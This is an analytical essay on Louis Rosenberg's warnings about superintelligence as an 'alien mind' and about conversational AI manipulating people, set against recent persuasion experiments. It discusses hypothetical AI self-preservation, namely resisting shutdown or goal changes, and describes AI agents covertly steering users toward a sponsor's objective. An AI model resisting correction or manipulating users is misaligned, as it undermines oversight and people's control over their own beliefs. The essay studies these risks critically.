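# Louis Rosenberg on AI as an Alien Mind and the AI Manipulation Problem

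## Rosenberg's career and his comparison of superintelligence to an alien arrival

Louis Rosenberg (born 1969) is an American engineer and entrepreneur. He works on artificial intelligence and on augmented reality, technology that adds computer-generated sights, sounds or touch to a person's experience of the real world. He earned all three of his degrees in mechanical engineering at Stanford University, the last a doctorate in 1994. He did much of his early research at the US Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory, where he built Virtual Fixtures, one of the first working augmented reality systems, in 1992.

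Computers of the time drew 3D graphics too slowly for a convincing scene, so Rosenberg used real robots. The user wore an exoskeleton that controlled two robot arms, and looked through binocular magnifiers that made those arms appear where the user's own arms were. The system added simulated barriers, fields and guides. These overlays helped the user much as a ruler helps someone draw a straight line quickly and well, by giving the hand an edge to push against. In tests based on Fitts's law, which predicts movement time from a target's distance and width, Rosenberg found that people did dexterous work significantly better with the overlays.

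In 1993 he founded Immersion Corporation, whose touch-feedback technology went into a Logitech mouse in 1999, and he ran it until 2000. He started another augmented reality company, Outland Research, in 2002, and joined the faculty of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in 2005. Since 2014 he has led Unanimous AI, which links groups of people into "swarms" that answer questions together.

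Rosenberg also writes fiction. In *Writings*, a list of his own work, he describes *Upgrade* (2012) as a graphic novel about an AI-powered metaverse that destroys humanity. *Monkey Room* (2014) is about the creation of a collective superintelligence, and *One of Us* (2021) is a children's book, also for adults, about the morality of building sentient machines. In a debate that the podcaster Kent Bye published as *Socratic Debate on Future of AI & XR from AWE 2025 Panel*, Rosenberg said he had grown increasingly worried over the previous five years about technology that demoralises or replaces people. *Upgrade* suggests that this worry is much older.

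### The alien on stage, in verse and in prose

Rosenberg's alien comparison goes back at least to *New Hope for Humans in an AI World* (2017), his talk at TEDxKC in Kansas City. He told the audience that an alien intelligence was heading for Earth, then revealed that it would come from a lab at Google, Facebook or a leading university. Startland News, a local news site, quoted him: "We have no reason to believe it will be friendly." He added that if it behaved anything like people, it would put itself first, at the expense of every creature it met. He proposed that people get smarter together, as a hive of bees does.

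He then turned the comparison into a picture book for adults, *Arrival Mind*, which came out on 25 October 2020 with drawings by Anastasia Khmelevska. The verse is just over two hundred words long. In it, people come to depend on an AI, tell themselves that they can always pull the plug, and fail to do it when the time comes. The narrator concludes, "We should have feared him as we would / If from a distant star." In a prose afterword, Rosenberg explains that nobody will have chosen the machine's character, because an artificial mind makes millions of small changes to its own structure until an intelligence emerges, instead of being written by engineers from careful rules.

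Jessica Nelson-Tyers, reviewing *Arrival Mind* for the magazine Andromeda Spaceways, admired it as a short thesis. She noticed that in Khmelevska's illustrations the alien, standing with its arms crossed, looks far more relatable than the AI with its tentacle-like cords. The reviewer for BookLife, a service for independent authors, praised the artwork and found the afterword "gratifyingly concrete", but complained that the story never specifies what could go wrong. That complaint is fair and also applies to some of the later prose.

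The name "arrival mind paradox" appears in the titles of two essays from October 2023. A month later Rosenberg set the argument out for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University that had asked experts how life would change by 2040. It goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, will probably exist by 2040.
2. It will have goals, morals and aspirations of its own.
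3. Like every intelligent creature humans have encountered, it will almost certainly put its own interests ahead of ours.
4. Training on human data will teach it to know humans. It will not make it human.
5. It will therefore know our weaknesses from the moment it arrives, while its own mind remains foreign to us.

Rosenberg argues that people should fear superintelligence far more than a mysterious ship speeding towards Earth, yet fear it less. He offers no survey to show that people fear it less. "Paradox" is also too strong a word for a fear that is out of proportion to a danger. The interesting question is whether superintelligence is really the greater danger.

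### Does intelligence bring self-interest?

Rosenberg's argument depends most on its least supported claim, that a superintelligence will put itself first. In Kansas City he qualified this claim with an "if". By 2023 he held that it would "almost certainly" do so, on the evidence that every intelligent creature we have ever met does.

That sample is large, but natural selection produced every animal in it, and natural selection favours animals that look after themselves and their kin. The sample therefore cannot show whether self-interest comes with intelligence or with evolution. Even within it, some animals do not act only for themselves. A worker honeybee, a member of the species Rosenberg holds up as a model for human decision-making, dies when it stings a mammal to defend the hive. Breeders have produced dogs that care a great deal about what people want. What a creature pursues seems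 to depend on what shaped it, and developers shape an AI system through training rather than natural selection.

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two theorists of advanced AI, made a better argument for a similar conclusion years before this essay. They pointed out that almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to keep running, to gather resources and to stop others from changing the goal. A theorem-proving machine with no self-interest would still prove more theorems if nobody cut its power. With this argument, Rosenberg could drop the assumption of selfishness and assume only a capable planner whose goals differ from ours.

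But the replacement supports a weaker claim than "almost certainly". Other parts of a system's goals can outweigh a reason to resist shutdown, and that reason matters mainly for systems that persistently pursue distant goals. Rosenberg is more careful near the end of the essay, when he asks, "If their goals are misaligned with ours, what chance do we have?" I think his whole case depends on whether their goals would be misaligned, and we can't learn how likely that is from stories about aliens.

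### Knowing humans and being human

Rosenberg's distinction between knowing humans and being human is logically sound. A poker player can read an opponent's fear without feeling afraid. Similarly, developers who train a system to predict text reward it for guessing what a grieving person would write next, whether or not it feels grief.

He goes too far, though, when he adds that the machines' brains will be "nothing like ours". A language model produces text with the same machinery that it uses to predict it, so human habits of phrasing, inference and judgement turn up in its behaviour. Bye made a stronger version of this point in 2025, when he argued that all the intelligence in AI comes from the humans whose data went into it. In July 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic described the internals of their model, Claude, as organised in a way "reminiscent of our own minds". (Bye cringes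 at such language, as he explains in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI* (2026).)

Rosenberg has also described similarities between AI and human minds. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Briefly's *Do AI models reason or regurgitate?*, he wrote that advanced AI systems turn what they read into abstract models of the world, and that "human brains do the same thing". His two essays are consistent only if AI is alien in its motives, so that it may model the world much as we do but pursue different goals. That view is reasonable, but narrower than the picture of a creature with a physiology unlike ours in almost every way. Similarity to humans is also not necessarily reassuring, since the human writing that AI systems learn from includes many examples of con men.

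The claim that a superintelligence will know us holds up, since an AI trained on the human record starts with knowledge of our languages and weaknesses, which a visitor from another star would have to learn. The claim that we will not know it is doubtful, because developers can copy a model, run it through a thousand staged situations, look inside it and retrain it, which nobody could do to an arriving alien.

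Rosenberg's favourite piece of evidence shows that researchers can inspect and alter some of a language model's internal workings, which no one could do to the crew of an alien spaceship. Researchers trained a small language model on the board game Othello and found a map of the board inside it. They then edited the map, changing which pieces the model treated as being on which squares. Rosenberg describes the training material as text about the rules, but it was sequences of moves, which if anything makes the result more striking. This is still a long way from understanding a frontier system.

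The alien ship also differs from a new AI in that it arrives with the engineering needed to cross interstellar space, while the AI starts out in somebody else's data centre. Another difference is that nobody can stop the ship from coming. In the afterword to *Arrival Mind*, Rosenberg wrote that we cannot stop AI from advancing and can only prepare. Three years later he wanted to ban one line of research, which makes sense only if people can prevent that part of AI's development.

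The comparison works best as a point about trust. Nobody would put a newly landed alien in charge of the power grid, but people do hand work to software that seems familiar and helpful. Rosenberg therefore advises against relying too much on AI and recommends keeping humans in the loop for critical decisions and vital infrastructure.

### Sentience and the calls for a ban and a pause

Rosenberg uses "sentience" to mean a sense of self that brings subjective experience and a will of its own. He finds attention schema theory, which Michael Graziano developed at Princeton, the most compelling theory of sentience.

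Rosenberg explains the theory using the example of a lion in the grass. To survive, a person has to work out whether the lion is attending to them or to the deer in between, and the brain does this by treating the lion as an entity with intentions. The brain also keeps an internal model of its own attention as it shifts from the lion to the wind to a feeling of hunger. It interprets this model in the same way, which creates the impression of a self whose intentions follow wherever attention goes. Rosenberg infers that engineers could build something similar, and that structural changes of this sort might make AI systems sentient by 2040. He presents it as one theory among many.

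If it is correct, it would explain how a machine might come to represent itself as a subject, but it would not obviously give the machine anything to want. Rosenberg's definition includes both experience and will, but the danger he describes requires only a will, or something that works like one. Chess engines, for example, beat people without experiencing anything, as far as anyone can tell.

This is a problem for his proposal that the world ban research that pushes AI towards sentience until there is "a much better handle" on the outcome. A ban that covered only inner experience would still let a lab build a system that has bad goals and plans how to reach them but feels nothing, and extending the ban to goal-directed planning would include the AI agents that companies already sell. *One of Us* raises the moral question of whether people ought to create beings that can feel at all, and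 that question seems a firmer basis for a ban than the danger to humans.

Rosenberg had written in favour of slowing down earlier that year. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Rosenberg lists "Why AI Needs to Pause", in Barron's on 30 March, and "Why AI might need to take a Time Out", in VentureBeat two days later. The letter's pause covered all training above GPT-4's level, whereas the ban he proposed in November would cover one direction of research and has no end date.

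His other main warning, about manipulation, does not depend on AI being sentient. He worried about a technology that can adapt itself to influence the person in front of it, whoever controls it, and he told the 2025 audience that the debate was not about whether AI becomes sentient. Whether users believe an AI is conscious may matter more here than whether it is. Voices of VR cites a survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, published in 2024, in which 67% of people attributed some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so.

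### From "scaling is not enough" to "denial"

In 2023 Rosenberg wrote that scaling up existing language models would not be enough to produce superintelligence or sentience, and that he expected significant innovations in the basic architecture first. By the end of 2025 he was criticizing people who said that AI had stalled. In a passage that C C (2025) reposted on an internet forum as *The rise of AI denialism*, he wrote that AI was improving at a stunning pace by any objective measure. He said that people who called its output slop, or the boom a bubble, were in the first stage of grief over the prospect of losing "cognitive supremacy" to machines. In the January 2026 essay he criticized the phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which likens language models to parrots that string words together without meaning. As quoted in *Briefly*,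 he called this an "outdated narrative" that gives the public a false sense of security about superintelligence.

These positions are compatible, because he had said that scale would need help from new ideas, and some have since been developed. In the 2025 debate, his co-author Alvin Wang Graylin said that almost all the recent gains were coming from changes in technique and algorithms. The most visible result is the "reasoning model", which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as a specially trained variant of the ordinary language model. The novelty was more in the training than in the architecture, so Rosenberg's forecast was about half right. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

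After that, it is hard to argue that AI had stalled in 2025, and a superintelligence by 2040 looks much less speculative than it did when Rosenberg wrote about it. Quanta's essayist thinks it is far from settled whether "reasoning" is the right word for what the models do. But the prediction of superintelligence is about what systems can do, so it can come true before that question is settled.

Rosenberg's diagnosis of grief does not follow from his being right about the pace. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), the lawyer Richard Stevens objected that Rosenberg named none of his denialists. He also pointed out that Rosenberg shifted from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, a way of coping with discomfort. Stevens writes for a centre that champions human exceptionalism, so he is not neutral, but his objection is a good one because someone's motive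 for a belief does not make it false. A critic could as easily attribute Rosenberg's fears to his having written about murderous machines since 2012.

### The debates with Bye, Graylin and Shannon

Rosenberg has also made the accusation of denial in person. He debated Bye, Graylin and Leslie Shannon, who scouts trends for Nokia, at the industry conference Augmented World Expo in June 2025 and June 2026. Rosenberg and Bye took the critical side both times, though they agreed on little.

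In 2025 Bye suggested that everyone might be in a collective delusion about what AI can do. Rosenberg agreed and said that people were also in denial about how powerful the systems were. Shannon argued that technology always changes jobs and brings benefits along with the losses. She gave the example of Finland, which lost its oral epic poets when writing spread but gained a literate population. Rosenberg replied, "I think that that's denial." He said that earlier machines had automated calculation, while AI systems automate planning and reasoning, and that the change is coming ten times faster. He predicted that human radiologists would be kept on only to sign insurance documents. When Shannon mentioned a radiologist friend who expected at least twenty more years of work, Rosenberg said, "Ask him in two years," which would be June 2027. Graylin accepted most of the dangers and expected machines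 to replace everybody's job eventually, but thought this could be good if governments provided for people.

After the 2026 debate, Bye wrote up his objections in about 30,000 words. His central objection is about meaning and follows a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. They define meaning as a relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. A system trained only on expressions has no access to the intent, so on this account the reader supplies whatever meaning its output seems to have.

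By Bye's account, Rosenberg and Graylin replied that technical advances had made the parrot paper out of date and that language models now contain world models. Bye answered in Voices of VR that higher benchmark scores do not invalidate a theoretical argument. He pointed out that Othello is a closed game on an eight-by-eight board. Later research suggests that the Othello model relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, with no sign that it plays out future moves.

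Bye has the stronger argument about Othello, which is weak evidence for a general understanding of the world. But that argument is much less useful against Rosenberg's claim about danger. Rosenberg defines superintelligence by ability, and a system that could out-plan and out-negotiate people would be a threat whether or not it understood what anyone meant to communicate. Bye responds that claims of superhuman ability rest on benchmarks that strip away context. This objection is somewhat persuasive for social judgement but much weaker for mathematics, because a proof is either valid or invalid.

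Bye also doubts that machines can get that far. He cites a formula from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which an answer of *n* steps is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n* if each step has a probability *e* of going wrong. With a 1% error rate and a thousand steps, that is about one chance in 23,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the answer wrong, so it doesn't apply to a model that notices and fixes its mistakes. The mathematics result of May 2026 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that long chains of machine reasoning are bound to fail.

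Bye's appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems does not help much either. The theorems show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable within it. A machine could be incomplete in that sense and still outdo people at nearly everything.

His more serious argument comes from Johannes Jaeger and colleagues, who hold that living things pick out what is relevant to them by a process that no algorithm can fully capture. If they are right, the premise that AI will have aspirations of its own is doubtful, because nothing would matter to it the way food matters to a bacterium. It could still pursue a goal that somebody gave it, and the argument from Omohundro and Bostrom requires only that.

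Rosenberg responded to Bye's overall scepticism by calling him an "AI denialist" who refused to face the pace of progress and the existential threat. Bye rejected the label because it presumes that his views have no merit, and in return called Rosenberg "a bit of an 'AI Doomer'". He quoted Bender's remark that boosters and doomers both describe AI as inevitable and immensely powerful, and disagree only about how it will turn out. He also wrote that the two-against-two debate had often felt like three against one, and that his supposedly anti-AI partner runs an AI company.

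## The AI manipulation problem and the evidence on machine persuasion

Rosenberg's second warning is about software that companies can already build. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023), a workshop paper from five months after ChatGPT came out, describes how conversational AI could weaken "epistemic agency", a person's control over their own beliefs. Conversational AI here means software that talks with a person in real time by text, voice or simulated face. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026), a chapter posted in January, extends the argument to AI glasses that see and hear what their wearer does.

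In both works he defines the AI manipulation problem by four steps:

1. The system tries to influence one particular person.
2. It detects how that person reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics in response.
4. It repeats the cycle until it reaches its influence objective, which is whatever the party behind the agent wants the person to buy, believe or do.

Rosenberg admits that this sounds abstract, and that humans "usually just call it — a conversation".

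### A thermostat for people

Rosenberg explains the danger with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system towards a goal by measuring it. His example is a thermostat, which runs a feedback loop. It measures the result of each action and uses the measurement to determine the next one.

| Part of the loop | In a heated house | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature on the dial | The influence objective of a sponsor or a state |
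| Sensor | A thermometer | Microphone, camera and the person's own words |
| Controller | The thermostat | The AI agent |
| Action | Heat | Arguments, tone of voice, images |
| System controlled | The house | The person |

The controller acts on the error, *e* = *r* − *y*, where *r* is the goal and *y* is the measurement. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the house is at 17, the error is three degrees and the heating comes on. In Rosenberg's version, *r* might be a customer who wants the car, and *y* the system's latest estimate of how much the customer wants it.

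The thermostat analogy makes persuasion look easier than it is. A thermostat works with a direct measurement of the temperature it controls, and heat always makes a house warmer. No instrument measures belief, so an AI agent must guess from words or a smile whether someone is being persuaded, and an argument that persuades one listener may annoy another. The feedback loop therefore works only as well as the agent can read the person and predict their response.

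### The couple in the coffeehouse

Rosenberg's main example is a man in a coffeehouse wearing AI glasses. He is looking for a new car, and a sponsor has paid the platform for the right to target him. While he glances away, the glasses add a photorealistic couple to the next table. They make small talk within earshot while the system watches his gaze and face for signs that he is listening. Once he is, they say how happy they are with a car they just bought. They talk about performance if he perks up at the mention of the engine, and drop the sound system if his attention fades when they get to it.

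The man never speaks, but his reactions, which he may not be aware of, steer the conversation. He can't argue back because he doesn't know that anyone is trying to persuade him.

The example is disturbing, but it combines a fake couple, a hidden sponsor, and a feedback loop. Even if the couple recited a fixed script, most people would feel cheated when they found out. So the example does not settle whether the feedback loop is what makes this manipulation.

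### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A good maths tutor goes through all four of Rosenberg's steps. The tutor sees a puzzled look, tries another example and keeps going until the pupil believes that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Parents who pay for the lessons are a third party with an objective. People don't call this manipulation, because the pupil knows what the tutor is trying to do and learns to check the answer.

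Rosenberg's critics have pointed out that human salespeople use the loop too. He replies that AI systems will be more perceptive and will remember which approaches work on each customer, but that is a difference of degree. A salesperson can use the loop to notice hesitation and answer it honestly, which is ordinary business, or to notice a customer's insecurity and play on it, which is manipulation. Better perception would make either approach more effective.

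The opposite difficulty arises when developers reward an assistant for answers that users like. The assistant may learn to tell users that their business plans are brilliant. Nobody chose that belief for them, so there is no influence objective in Rosenberg's sense, unless the objective is to keep them subscribed. But they have less control over their beliefs than before.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, offers a better way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. It defines rational persuasion as having open goals and offering facts and reasons that the person is free to weigh. Manipulation gets around the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This definition of manipulation covers the dishonest salesperson and probably the flatterer, but not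 the tutor or the honest salesperson. It also covers a single well-aimed lie, which involves no feedback loop. Rosenberg's four steps are therefore more useful for explaining what could make manipulation powerful than what makes it wrong.

A model may adopt dubious tactics without being told to use them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote sponsored books. Models with a persuasive goal used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones, and personalised the pitch 65 points more often. They also attached caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books. Models without a persuasive goal described both kinds of book similarly.

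Rosenberg likens current social media campaigns to buckshot fired at broad groups, and conversational agents to "heat seeking missiles". He overstates the contrast, since advertising platforms already use a person's clicks to choose their next advert. A conversational agent adapts faster, though, and can write a new argument at every turn. Rosenberg also ranks deepfakes, forged recordings of real people, as a lesser danger. There is a good case for that ranking, because a deepfake is a fixed recording that others can examine and debunk, whereas an agent could mislead a person with carefully chosen true statements in a conversation that nobody else hears.

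### Seven asymmetries

Rosenberg's 2026 chapter lists seven ways the user is at a disadvantage to the agent. One is familiarity asymmetry, in which the agent may know the user's age, politics and favourite teams, while the user knows nothing about the agent and draws conclusions from an invented face and voice. Emotional asymmetry means the agent can read the user's feelings but only fabricates its own. Continuity asymmetry means the platform can learn over months which tactics work on a user who believes they are meeting a series of strangers.

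He also expects the agent to be more capable than the user. It can draw on a nearly unlimited store of facts and cherry-pick points that nobody could check in time (information asymmetry). It will probably be trained in sales, negotiation and cognitive biases (strategic asymmetry), and it will come to reason and plan better than the user (intelligence asymmetry). Users who are aware of these advantages and think the assistant is much smarter than they are may stop thinking critically about what it tells them (authority asymmetry).

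Not all of these asymmetries are new, since con artists also fake their feelings and know more about the con than their victims do. Rosenberg's evidence for strategic asymmetry is DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego. It's an odd choice, because Rosenberg fears that an agent will study the particular person it is targeting, while DeepNash learned by playing against itself and does not study its opponent.

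### Reading faces, voices and pupils

Rosenberg's reply about salespeople depends on machines reading emotion better than people do. He says AI can detect "micro-expressions" too subtle for human observers, as well as faint changes in facial blood flow and pupil size.

Two of the papers he cites support less than that. Li and colleagues, in *Towards Reading Hidden Emotions* (2018), built software that beat people at labelling micro-expressions in clips already known to contain one. When it had to find the expressions first, as a live system would, it did about as well as people. Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues, also in 2018, found that facial colour conveys emotion, but their evidence was that human observers can read it.

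The bigger difficulty is that facial movements are not a reliable guide to emotion, as Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 research review. People scowl only around 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating. The pitch and loudness of a voice show whether someone is worked up more clearly than whether they are pleased. Pupils widen with interest, but also with fear, mental effort and dim light. In the coffeehouse, Rosenberg wrongly has the man's pupils contract when the couple says something provocative, since emotional arousal normally widens them.

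The feedback loop could still work despite this. The system in the coffeehouse needs a signal that predicts which topic will hold the man's attention, and it could find one without detecting whether he is happy. The direction of his gaze might be enough. A company with millions of recorded conversations could look for such signals without a theory of emotion. We don't know how much they would add to what people reveal in words, and the large persuasion experiments couldn't measure this because they used text.

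### Machines against expert persuaders

Rosenberg predicted in 2023 that AI agents would be highly skilled persuaders, and he was right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

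| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the second experiment, the researchers gave them a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The tool didn't improve their results significantly.

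The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and machine, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

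This result fits poorly with Rosenberg's theory. The slowed-down AI still had the feedback loop, since it could read each message and tailor its reply, but it lost its superhuman edge. That edge came from the "overwhelming barrage of factual information" that he describes under information asymmetry, which an agent can produce without feedback. The test isn't perfect, because short messages also leave less room for tailoring, and the researchers had told the AI to stick to an information-heavy strategy. An agent free to switch tactics might have done better.

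Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This threatens epistemic agency even if nobody is monitoring the listener's physical reactions, such as changes in their pupils.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

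When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The agents Rosenberg describes would talk to people every day, though, and it is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

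### What adjusting to the person adds

Earlier experiments tested parts of the loop more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. With GPT-4o, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive. This agrees with Rosenberg's view that talking to a customer persuades better than handing over a brochure. But a nine-minute conversation can include far more facts than a 200-word message, so the result can't show how much the back-and-forth itself contributed.

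The study found little support for familiarity asymmetry. The researchers gave some models each participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine personal details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence more favourable to Rosenberg, a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. A platform with years of records would also have much more information about a person than a questionnaire provides. Still, anyone who claims that personal data makes AI irresistible has to explain the small effect in this study.

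The closest match to Rosenberg's loop was a "reward model", a second AI that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the highest-scoring one. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points with open-source models. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o. With leading commercial models the gain was only 0.63 points.

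The reward model also made the open-source models state 1.15 more facts per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each fact adds 0.30 points, so the extra facts explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest could come from adapting to the person or from better arguments that would have worked on anybody. An experiment could separate these by hiding the participant's messages from the reward model. Until someone runs it, the result is modest support for Rosenberg's mechanism, and it comes only from text conversations.

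Manipulative tactics did not reliably make AI more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided cards as a control. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. The researchers instructed some versions to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and others not to deceive. In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8% of the other's, but the two did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views, and both changed them more than the cards did. On supplements, the manipulative version did reverse more people's preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, which is a reason for caution about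 experiments done only on British volunteers.

### Experts who went along with the machine

There is some evidence for authority asymmetry. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that an agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 specialists in causal inference in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper that Anthropic's piece summarises. Each specialist spent about an hour using the coding agent Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and switch its recommendation if the data clearly favoured the other option.

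The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, written for Gizmodo, that analysts who had already favoured the other option switched in 60% of cases. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

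"Hacked" is too strong. Wright says the analysts were apparently passing off Claude's reasoning as their own without realising it, but Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Going along is sensible when both options are defensible and the farm is fictional. The agent's lean also moved the final recommendation to expand or end the programme by only 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

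The 86% is still a very large effect, and the agent achieved it without deceiving people or reading their emotions. The experiment supports Rosenberg's worry that people will defer to AI, but it isn't evidence for his feedback loop. It also can't show whether people deferred because they respected the machine's intelligence or because deferring was convenient.

### Elections

Rosenberg says little about elections in either work, although his 2023 paper starts with democracy. He argues that citizens who lose their epistemic agency become easy targets for propaganda with authoritarian aims, and that AI agents could talk people into supporting "politicians that you'd naturally reject".

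Lin and colleagues tested something close to this in experiments published in 2025, in which an AI argued for a candidate in conversation with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. It moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten. Here too, the AI persuaded people mostly with relevant facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

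Effects of that size could decide a close election if they reached enough voters and lasted until polling day. Fading matters less for a campaign that talks to people in the final week. Reaching enough voters is harder, because the participants were volunteers in paid surveys, and few undecided voters will spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot unpaid. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but voters can ignore them. The assistants Rosenberg describes would reach people more easily, since people would already be talking to them all day about other things.

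## Virtual spokespeople, wearable assistants and the rules Rosenberg proposes

Rosenberg expects adverts to move from screens into people's surroundings. In his 2026 chapter, he uses "virtual product placement" to mean a promotional object or event that a platform adds to someone's surroundings for a paying sponsor. A sports fan might see a passer-by in their team's jersey, with an advert on it for a sports bar a few blocks ahead. Other people on the street might see a different advert, or none.

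A virtual spokesperson is a simulated person who promotes a third party's interests in conversation. Rosenberg thinks shops, restaurants and gyms will use virtual spokespeople because they cost less than staff. The software could change the character's gender, hair, clothes, accent and mannerisms to suit each customer, based on the customer's reactions in the moment and records of earlier encounters.

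It could also blend a little of the customer's own face into the character's. Rosenberg calls this "familial mirroring", because people may trust a face that resembles their relatives. Decent evidence suggests it would work. In experiments published in 2008, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues blended voters' photographs into pictures of politicians. Voters preferred unfamiliar candidates whose pictures included some of their own features, and they didn't notice the blending. A week before the 2004 election, blending voters' faces with those of George W. Bush and John Kerry swayed independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. The tactic seems to work best with unfamiliar faces, which virtual spokespeople usually have.

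The platform could also alter the user's surroundings. Brighter light might draw a shopper towards the expensive aisle, and simulated construction fences might hide a homeless encampment that a city doesn't want people to see.

### Why a phantom is harder to discount than a banner

Rosenberg fears these adverts more than ordinary ones because of distal attribution, in which the brain places a sensation in the outside world. His example is a hiker who puts a walking stick down on soft mud. The nerves fire in the hiker's body, but the hiker feels soft ground at the far end of the stick and adjusts the next step. The brain can also get this wrong. When Rosenberg sits in a car wash and the rollers move past his windows, he often feels his parked car moving.

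Software can exploit the process if its additions behave consistently. They have to stay in place as the wearer moves, respond naturally to touch and interact properly with real objects. Sight, sound and touch must also be synchronized. In the Virtual Fixtures studies, a delay of 70 milliseconds between them could spoil the effect. Fine detail matters much less. A dark room feels as real as a lit one, but it would stop feeling real if your leg passed through the table.

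A film projected on a wall doesn't meet these conditions, so viewers can treat it as a picture and don't think the scene continues into the next room. A well-made virtual object has no frame to remind the wearer that somebody put it there.

Distal attribution explains why a virtual person seems to be in the room, but not why anyone would believe what it says, since people can distrust a real salesman standing in front of them. The man in the coffeehouse lowers his guard because he thinks the couple are customers. A visible mark showing that they aren't would remove most of the danger, even if his brain still placed them at the next table.

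### Tool or prosthetic

Rosenberg thinks people will want these devices anyway. He uses "augmented mentality" for the abilities a person gains from an assistant that sees and hears what they do and offers advice unprompted. In *"Our Next Reality" Book Debates Future of XR + AI*, a 2024 Voices of VR interview about his book, he imagined glasses that point out a symptom to a doctor or a bad weld to an engineer. He predicts that people without such a device will be at a disadvantage, which will push them to buy one.

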